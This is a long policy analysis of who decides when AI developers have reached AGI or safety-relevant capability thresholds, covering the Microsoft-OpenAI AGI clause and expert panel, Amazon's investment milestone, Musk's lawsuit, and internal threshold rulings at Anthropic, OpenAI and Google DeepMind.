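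The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also has a financial interest. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Fortune quoted its chair, Bret Taylor, as saying that the more the company succeeds, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth". The nonprofit intends to spend the money on philanthropy, but it would still benefit from a declaration that raised the share price.

Employees who own shares have a similar interest, and some of them run the tests that an adjudicator would need. Their incentive is strongest just before they are allowed to sell. An announcement can also help a developer recruit, because researchers may want to work on the first AGI and share offers look more valuable. This benefit is hard to measure, since a strong new model would attract applicants whatever the company called it.

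Traders are in a different situation because they can bet against AGI being reached. Someone who has bet that no company will announce AGI by December benefits if a spokesperson qualifies a claim enough that it doesn't count as an announcement, regardless of what the model can do. An employee who trades on such a question may also know the test results before the public does. Adjudicators should therefore disclose their bets as well as their shares.

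### Reasons to deny or delay

Reaching a high capability level can impose duties on a developer under its own safety policy, and governments may add others. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". If a rule applied only above a certain capability level, every developer near that level would have a reason to argue that its system fell below it.

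Similarly, in a liability case, a company that has announced that its system matches a skilled professional will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the system to carry out a complicated fraud. A plaintiff would quote the announcement, although it doesn't prove that the company was careless.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, company leaders Altman and Brockman nevertheless argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Someone would have to measure that capability before enforcing a limit. A limit on every developer could also protect a leading company from competitors, so the proposal is weak evidence that OpenAI is acting against its own interests.

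A regulator, as a public body, doesn't depend on developers' share prices, but it has interests of its own. Accepting an early claim could justify a larger budget and new powers, while rejecting a correct one could damage the regulator's reputation by leaving it to blame for whatever followed.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to assist another project that nears AGI first, but only if that project is "value-aligned." The promise is supposed to prevent a race, but it gives OpenAI a reason to deny that a rival is close to AGI or that the rival is value-aligned. It also gives OpenAI a reason to announce its own AGI early, because no other project could then get there first and OpenAI would escape the promise.

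The promise may now have little force. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists it, along with the rest of the charter, among the commitments that survived in 2025. But the principles Altman published in April 2026 omit it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is only a weak test of the clause. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures and responded with new models and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI was therefore competing with Anthropic instead of assisting it. But a commercial lead doesn't mean that Anthropic was close to AGI, and OpenAI may have sincerely believed that Anthropic did not meet the clause's condition.

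### Amazon's $35 billion condition

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Reuters could not verify the terms. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the second payment would follow "when certain conditions are met".

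In Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator, GeekWire found that either a flotation or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the public version of the contract blacks out the term's definition. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a later filing that refers to "OpenAI meeting specified milestones", and notes that the *Financial Times* had identified the milestone as AGI. The filings therefore show that an undisclosed milestone existed, but the claim that it was AGI rests on news reports.

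In CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), Altman seemed to deny that the new investment had an AGI clause, saying that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". But the reported Amazon term would have released money at AGI rather than ended the deal, so his answer doesn't rule it out.

The public filings do not show who would have decided whether OpenAI had met the milestone. According to GeekWire, either company could ask a court to enforce the agreement, and both gave up the right to a jury. If OpenAI had announced it had met the milestone and Amazon had refused to pay, a judge might have had to interpret the definition, unless the hidden text assigned that job to someone else.

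The condition no longer applies, because Amazon paid without waiting for it to be met. After its first $15 billion, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to 金融界's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI 500亿美元全额投资 分阶段投入C轮优先股* (2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's quarterly filing. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, puts the resulting stake at about 5%. Citing the *Financial Times*, 张 reports in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* that neither trigger had occurred. Brockman's comments on AGI in September could therefore no longer bring about this investment.

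Amazon received shares in return for its $35 billion, so the money was not a prize for reaching AGI. The milestone offered OpenAI certainty about when the cash would arrive. That certainty could matter a great deal to a company that spent $34 billion in 2025, but it was worth much less than $35 billion.

### Whether companies acted as their interests predicted

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it an incentive to declare AGI before April 2026, but it did not. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would use a high-performing model to declare AGI prematurely, and calls the expert panel a win for Microsoft because OpenAI could previously decide alone. OpenAI may have had less freedom than this suggests, since an earlier contract reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

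OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI. On February 27, 2026, the Microsoft revenue share gave Altman a reason to say that AGI had arrived, and Amazon's $35 billion may have given him another. But when CNBC's interviewer asked how far away AGI was, he declined to give a timeline and said that people define it in different ways. Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract.

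Altman may have believed that OpenAI did not have AGI. He also had self-interested reasons not to declare it, because a panel could have publicly rejected the claim, and a fight with Microsoft could have disrupted OpenAI's supply of computing power. The possibility of a declaration may have been more useful in negotiations than an actual one. Fortune describes OpenAI's earlier power to decide as a possible "leverage point", though the terms of the April deal do not show whether OpenAI used it that way.

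Brockman said "we're there" only after the contractual reward had gone, the opposite of what would be expected if that reward were his only incentive. A broader account of his incentives fits better, since by September he could attract attention with the claim without submitting it to a panel that might reject it. But OpenAI also had a much stronger model in September than in February, so the timing cannot show whether the contract change or the better model made him more willing to speak.

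Huang's announcement and Legg's doubts match their employers' interests more closely, though each man may have meant what he said. Such an interest is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

The valuation motive doesn't explain Altman's comments well. Shortly before the Astra launch, he dismissed AGI as a marketing term, although OpenAI still needed investors. In April, according to Euronews, he had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". A company determined to raise its valuation by announcing AGI would presumably have coordinated its president and chief executive better. Anthropic was even closer to going public, yet the most prominent declarations that autumn came from OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive.

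Amazon is also an awkward case, because an investor trying to keep its cash would have waited for a trigger or for the obligation to expire at the end of 2028. 张 reports that Amazon instead agreed to pay the full amount after OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI properly. Amazon's interest in gaining a large cloud customer outweighed any benefit from arguing about a milestone.

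The clearest case of a developer ruling against its immediate interest was OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, which came with a delay and limits on access. OpenAI also stood to benefit, because the ruling drew attention to how powerful the model was, and a false denial could have been very expensive if someone had later used Astra in a major attack. But OpenAI accepted definite losses in exchange for uncertain benefits, which a developer that always chose the most profitable label in the short term would not have done.

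## Appointing a panel by contract: Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft each had billions of dollars at stake in the date of AGI, so neither was well placed to judge when it had arrived. But for years their contract left that judgment to OpenAI's board. In October 2025 they agreed that outside experts would check any declaration of AGI, and six months later they removed AGI from the contract altogether.

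### OpenAI's board as the only judge

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. In Willison's history of the clause that limited this access, the earliest version is OpenAI's statement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI itself.

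The companies used two descriptions of AGI. In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote that an AGI would master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. The 36-page contract stayed private until it became a trial exhibit in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's charter.

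The two tests could give opposite results. A system that did most office and factory jobs slightly better than the people who hold them might pass the contract's test but fail the announcement's if it wasn't a world expert in anything. The reverse might happen with a system that had expert knowledge of every science but couldn't run a warehouse.

OpenAI's board had the power to decide that the company had reached AGI and to cut off Microsoft's access. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. In Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology startups, called it "unusual" for a board to make such a decision. She added that this board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, which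 was the main argument for trusting it.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies added a financial condition, which The Information revealed in December 2024. Under the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the condition as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

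Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but the reported wording refers to the ability to generate them, which accountants can't audit. Anyone judging this would have had to forecast how much the system would earn, over how many years and against which competitors. If the condition had required profits already earned, OpenAI could not have met it soon, because it was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

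Profit also depends on things other than capability. OpenAI could earn little from a very capable system if competition forced it to sell at cost, or a lot from a mediocre one that showed advertising to a billion users. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, since it would have stopped OpenAI from ending their rights before its technology could earn enough to pay them in full.

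The argument continued despite the added condition. By 2025 OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* describes the negotiations as acrimonious, partly because the companies could not agree on what AGI meant.

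### What depended on the panel

Under the compromise Microsoft and OpenAI reached in their agreement of October 28, 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's announcement linked several rights and duties to AGI, though not all of them to the panel's verdict.

| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
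| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right to offer its models to software developers through Azure | "Until" AGI, with no mention of whether a declaration was enough |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI |
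| Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products | At the end of 2032, whatever the panel found |

The difference between declaring AGI and verifying it could have mattered a great deal. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had rejected the claim in June, then under the announced wording the limits on Microsoft's computing power would have ended in January, while OpenAI would have owed its revenue share throughout. The announcement does not say whether the limits would have returned in June, or whether Azure would have lost its exclusivity in the meantime.

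Under the old clause, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology. The new terms, shown in the last row of the table, let Microsoft use even models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could therefore accept an outside judge at much lower risk. Under the worst verdict, it would have lost income, exclusivity and research secrets but kept the models behind its own products.

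Unreleased models were an exception. The announcement counted models intended only for research or internal use as part of OpenAI's research methods. If the panel had verified AGI in an internal model, Microsoft could have lost its rights to that model while keeping its rights to everything OpenAI had released. This would have given OpenAI a reason to submit an unreleased system to the panel, and unreleased systems are the hardest for outsiders to check.

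The announcement also gave the panel no way to act before OpenAI declared AGI, and it gave Microsoft no right to bring a case. The panel could stop a premature declaration, which Microsoft feared, but it would have been little use if Microsoft had wanted the limits on its computing power to end and OpenAI had not declared AGI.

### What the companies never published

The announcement left out nearly everything about how the panel would work:

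- It did not explain who would appoint the members, how many there would be or what "independent" meant.
- It gave no definition of AGI and no criteria for applying one.
- It did not promise the members access to the model, its training records or OpenAI's internal test results.
- It set no deadline for a verdict.
- It did not mention appeals, or whether OpenAI could try again after a rejection.
- It did not explain who would pay the members.

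TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* welcomed the panel as an outside check and said the deal made AGI "a formal, technical milestone". That is hard to accept when nobody outside the two companies could read the definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision themselves. This may be too harsh, because the contract could have contained strict rules on independence that the announcement left out, though outsiders could not check.

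Altman and Nadella had no common definition of AGI or timeline for reaching it in a joint podcast, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also announced a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. A company can set its own research goals this way, but a panel can't use a standard that one party intends to write after seeing the result.

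On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure people that their partnership had not changed. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement implies that the contract contained a definition and a process, but it describes neither.

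The definition in the 2019 exhibit may not be the one that applied in February 2026. The profit condition is the most doubtful part, because it depended on limits to the early investors' returns, and OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 replaced those limited returns with ordinary shares. The companies would have had to rewrite the condition, drop it or keep a figure that no longer corresponded to anything in OpenAI's finances.

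Neither company publicly named a member of the panel, and no case before it has been made public. OpenAI made no formal declaration in the 181 days between the agreement and its replacement, so the panel had nothing to decide. It may never have had any members, since contracts often let the parties wait to choose experts until a dispute arises. Waiting saves money, but the parties must then agree on the experts when they are least likely to trust each other.

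### How expert determination works

The panel resembles expert determination, a common device in contract law. Two parties agree to have a specialist answer a defined question and to accept the answer as binding. The expert's authority comes entirely from this contract. Companies use expert determination to value shares, settle the final accounts after a takeover or decide whether a new power plant performs as its builder promised.

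Arbitration is closer to a private trial. An arbitrator hears evidence and argument from both sides and can usually decide the whole dispute, including points of law. An expert normally answers a narrower question, may investigate it personally and need not hold a hearing unless the contract requires one. The winner of an arbitration in the United States can turn the award into a court judgment under the Federal Arbitration Act, and the New York Convention of 1958 commits more than 170 countries to enforcing foreign awards. A party that wins an expert determination but isn't paid usually has to sue for breach of contract.

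Courts rarely reopen either kind of decision just because it was wrong. A US court can set aside an arbitration award for fraud, evident bias, serious procedural unfairness or a decision beyond the arbitrator's powers. When an expert made the decision, courts mainly ask whether the expert did what the contract required. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1989), the English Court of Appeal held the buyer and sellers of a company's shares to an accounting firm's figure without considering whether it was correct. The court would have intervened if the accountants had departed from their instructions in an important way, for example by valuing shares in the wrong company. In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), the English High Court likewise said that an expert's wrong answer binds the parties unless the expert answered the wrong question.

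American states distinguish expert determination from arbitration in different ways. In *Penton Business Media v Informa* (2018), Delaware's Court of Chancery treated an accounting firm as an expert with authority over particular accounting disputes and kept the interpretation of the contract for itself. California's arbitration statute covers agreements for "valuations, appraisals, and similar proceedings", so a clause that Delaware would treat as expert determination might count as arbitration in California. The October announcement does not specify the governing law or use either term.

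A ruling on AGI would be awkward for an expert because it combines measurement with interpretation. A panel applying the 2019 definition might have decided that "work" meant work done on a computer, and verified AGI on that basis. Microsoft could have objected that the economy's valuable work includes physical jobs. If the contract let the panel interpret the definition, Microsoft would probably have had to accept the result. If interpretation was left to the courts, a judge could have ruled that the panel had answered the wrong question, and its finding would have had no effect. The companies could have prevented this dispute only by defining "work" beforehand or by stating that the panel's interpretation was final.

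### What a workable clause would have contained

The 2019 definition would have to be much more precise before anyone could apply it. For example, "most economically valuable work" could mean most work by wages or most jobs. A system that outperformed people in occupations accounting for 55% of wages but 40% of jobs would pass on the first reading and fail on the second. The definition also omits how reliable the system must be and which workers count. A usable contract would settle these points in a technical appendix, with a list of occupations, sample tasks for each and a pass mark.

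A workable clause would also have needed rules for the procedure:

- Each company would choose one member, and those two would choose a chair. If they failed to agree within, say, 30 days, a named outside body would appoint one.
- Members could not hold shares in either company directly or have worked for either recently. A ban on every financial connection would be impractical, since almost any stock index fund holds Microsoft shares.
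- OpenAI would identify the exact model, harness and computing budget in its declaration, and the panel could test that same system on tasks OpenAI had not seen.
- The panel would have a deadline, and the clause would state what happened if it missed the deadline.
- The companies would share the cost equally, whatever the verdict, so that no member's pay depended on the answer.
- After a rejection, OpenAI would have to wait for a set period or produce a substantially different system before declaring AGI again.
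- The clause would state whether the panel could interpret the definition, and on what grounds either company could go to court.

Payments during the panel's review would have needed a separate rule, because delay favored Microsoft. An escrow account would have removed most of that advantage. OpenAI would have paid the disputed share to a neutral third party from the day it declared AGI until the panel ruled. The third party would then have returned the money to OpenAI if the panel verified AGI, or passed it to Microsoft if not, so the verdict would have applied from the date of the declaration.

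None of these provisions is unusual, and takeover contracts contain versions of most of them. The appendix would have been much harder to agree on than the procedure, because every choice in it would have moved the expected date of AGI. In negotiating its definitions, the companies would in effect have been bargaining over that date.

### Elon Musk's request for a court ruling

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board three years later, sued the company in California in March 2024. His complaint asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. Musk argued that Microsoft's license excluded AGI, so it would not cover GPT-4 if GPT-4 was AGI.

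Musk wanted a judge to decide because he didn't trust the board. Altman had returned as chief executive in November 2023, days after the previous board dismissed him, and most of that board's members had left. In a passage of the complaint that Reason reproduces, Musk alleged that the new members lacked substantial AI expertise and were "ill equipped by design" to decide independently whether OpenAI had attained AGI. The old clause did have a real weakness, because it left the ruling to whoever controlled the board. But Musk had an interest too, since his own AI company, xAI, competed with OpenAI and was a plaintiff by the time of the *First Amended Complaint* (2024).

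Musk withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. The new *Complaint* (2024) sought declaratory relief, a ruling that states people's legal rights without awarding money. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces the wording of the claim. Musk first asked the court to declare the license void. If the license was valid, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other "next generation large language models" were AGI.

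The request faced serious obstacles. Musk was not a party to the license, and by his own account the defendants denied that the models were AGI. A court would also have had to consider whether the contract left the decision to OpenAI's board. If it did, a judge might have reviewed only whether the board acted in good faith. GPT-4 was also a poor candidate for AGI. It answered questions in a chat window and could hardly count as "highly autonomous", and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it 27% on their ten-domain score. A judge would have found the phrase "next generation" even harder to apply, because it covered systems that OpenAI had not yet built.

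No court answered the question. By the trial in spring 2026, only four claims remained: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust (Quartz, 2026). None required a finding that a model was AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported, and stopped both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI. The term came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the lawyers hardly discussed it directly.

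On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that both claims before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed because of the time limit. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal.

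A ruling on GPT-4 would have had little effect on Microsoft by then. Its license had covered models built after AGI since October 2025, so the exclusion Musk based his request on no longer existed. The lawsuit is relevant here mainly because it made the 2019 contract public.

### Why the companies removed the trigger

On April 27, 2026, the day jury selection began in Musk's case, Microsoft and OpenAI announced another amendment to their agreement, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030 regardless of what its technology could do. Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company.

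The announcement does not mention AGI, the panel, or Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the panel could have ended before 2030. Willison inferred from the phrase about "technology progress" that the clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* draws the same conclusion. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger supports this interpretation.

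The companies may have given up on the panel because nobody could have ruled on AGI. They had argued over the meaning of the term in 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AGI was "not a super useful term". Experts in the field had no agreed definition, so a panel might have split or reached a verdict that the losing company challenged in court.

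The reported history of the negotiations suggests a commercial reason for the changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to offer products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella then reportedly negotiated the changes personally over several weeks. Most of the new terms deal with the cloud conflict. Foley quotes two analysts who also gave commercial explanations. One said that neither company was clearly in the lead any longer, and the other said that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working with Anthropic.

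The order of events also counts against the idea that the panel had failed. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause in 2025, before the panel existed, and the panel never heard a case. The companies also had a reason to prefer fixed dates to even a perfect panel. A panel that ruled correctly on the day of a declaration still could not have told them in April 2026 whether the payments would stop in 2027 or continue until 2030, and both companies needed to plan for those years. Fixed dates provide the "certainty" and "greater predictability" that Microsoft and OpenAI gave as their aims.

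The difficulty of judging AGI probably made fixed dates more attractive. Verified AGI would have ended Azure's exclusivity, so in theory OpenAI could have declared AGI, persuaded the panel to verify it, and made a deal with Amazon without Microsoft's consent. It negotiated with Microsoft instead, perhaps partly because it expected a long dispute over an unclear standard.

The commercial explanation is the better supported of the two, so the end of the panel is little evidence of whether experts could rule on AGI. Evidence that they could not would include, for example, records of the companies failing to agree on a member or a test, or an abandoned draft appendix. Neither company has published anything like that.

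## Letting developers rule on their own systems

With the expert panel gone, OpenAI alone decides whether to declare that it has reached AGI. From the start, developers have also judged whether their own models reach capability thresholds. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and all three policies leave that decision to the developer.

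### Who decides at each developer

| Step | Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | OpenAI (April 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Its own specialists, with some outside testers | Its own teams, with some outside testers | Its own teams, with some outside testers |
| Who recommends | The specialists who draft the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff | The staff who write the safety case |
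| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person he designates | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and a separate trust must approve in one special case | The board | The policy names nobody |
| What the public sees | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, plus system cards | A system card for each major model | Model cards and some longer safety reports |

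Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists assess its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may build or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members appoint some of the directors and own no Anthropic shares.

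Anthropic's board and trust must themselves approve a Risk Report only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors have similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic can also announce in a Risk Report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

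Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The same person can therefore help write a threshold, decide what it means and rule on whether a model has crossed it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the officer in 2026 was Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders.

Some of the checks on these two people are internal. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, though Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

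The trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes from Anthropic's stock market prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each type of danger, High and Critical. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and proposed safeguards, then makes a recommendation that the company's leadership may accept or reject. The board can reverse leadership's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee handles most of this oversight and can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and that its chair would not sit on the company's own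 board. On paper, this is the strongest power to overrule management at any of the three developers.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model's general release.

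### The OpenAI board's power over AGI

None of these procedures covers AGI. OpenAI addressed that separately in 2023, writing in a description of its corporate structure that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". That sentence gave no procedure for the decision and did not commit the board to testing a system, hearing from Microsoft or publishing its reasons.

The power has since lost its practical effect. The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft left it to "OpenAI" to declare AGI, without mentioning the board, and OpenAI did not repeat the 2023 sentence when it described its new structure. The board could still pass a resolution that OpenAI had reached AGI, as any company's board could, but since April 2026 doing so would not change any known payment or license.

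The board kept its power to stop a release after the restructuring. This power may be more useful than the power to declare AGI, because a committee can stop the release of a model it thinks is too dangerous without first agreeing on whether the model is AGI.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it said that, unlike with earlier models, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

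In a small trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The result suggested that Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold but could not show that it had, because a good written plan is still far from a working weapon.

Anthropic could act on this evidence because it had changed its rule in October 2024. Before then, it had relied on tests specified in advance. The new rule required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and to apply the stronger safeguards if it couldn't. This suits a threshold with modest consequences, since applying the safeguards by mistake would mean some unnecessary filters and refused questions. It would have worked badly for AGI under the old Microsoft contract, because OpenAI could have ended its payments just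 by showing that nobody could rule out AGI.

The ruling didn't delay Opus 4, which went on sale the same day. Anthropic did firmly conclude that the model didn't need protections at the next level up, ASL-4.

### OpenAI's Critical ruling on Astra

OpenAI began with the same kind of precaution. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days.

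By the launch 27 days later, OpenAI had turned the precaution into a finding. It wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", the first of its models to do so, and confirmed the classification in Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI explained before the launch that a model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. The other, in the framework's 2025 wording, is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In its launch statement, OpenAI describes only the first ability and says Astra needs "the right tools and access" for it.

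Outsiders could not easily repeat this ruling. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the test had no harder tasks left and the threshold concerns real systems, so OpenAI used expert judgment to decide whether Astra had met it. Because the ruling went against OpenAI's immediate interest, it needed less outside checking than a finding that Astra fell just short of Critical would have.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

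The third ruling concerned the pace of Anthropic's research. The company's policy has a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI might cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
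- The earlier rate is the fastest sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

"Double" here means as much progress in one year as the old rate would produce in two. Anthropic gives the example of a company that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which multiplies its effective computing power by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so at double the rate the company would achieve that increase in one year.

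Within four months, Anthropic went from denying that it had met this condition to announcing that it had:

- In August, the public Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products.
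- On November 2, an amended prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company said that its current models had not crossed it, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*.
- On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
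- On November 10, a second amendment announced that Anthropic had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy allows a ruling based on expectation. A good argument for this is that safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waited until it had observed a doubling would start too late. But an outsider can't check an expectation against a test result, and Anthropic's forecast rests on plans and unreleased models that only its staff can see.

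The ruling had limited effect. The policy links the threshold to ambitious security projects, extensive logging of internal AI development and outside review. It requires a pause only in a few circumstances, for example when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. At a minimum, Anthropic must commission an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic had just ruled that its newest released model did not cross it, so it is unclear whether a ruling about future models triggers that duty.

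### METR's disagreement with the August report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, read the private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought that the report understated the acceleration and that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

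The private version was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

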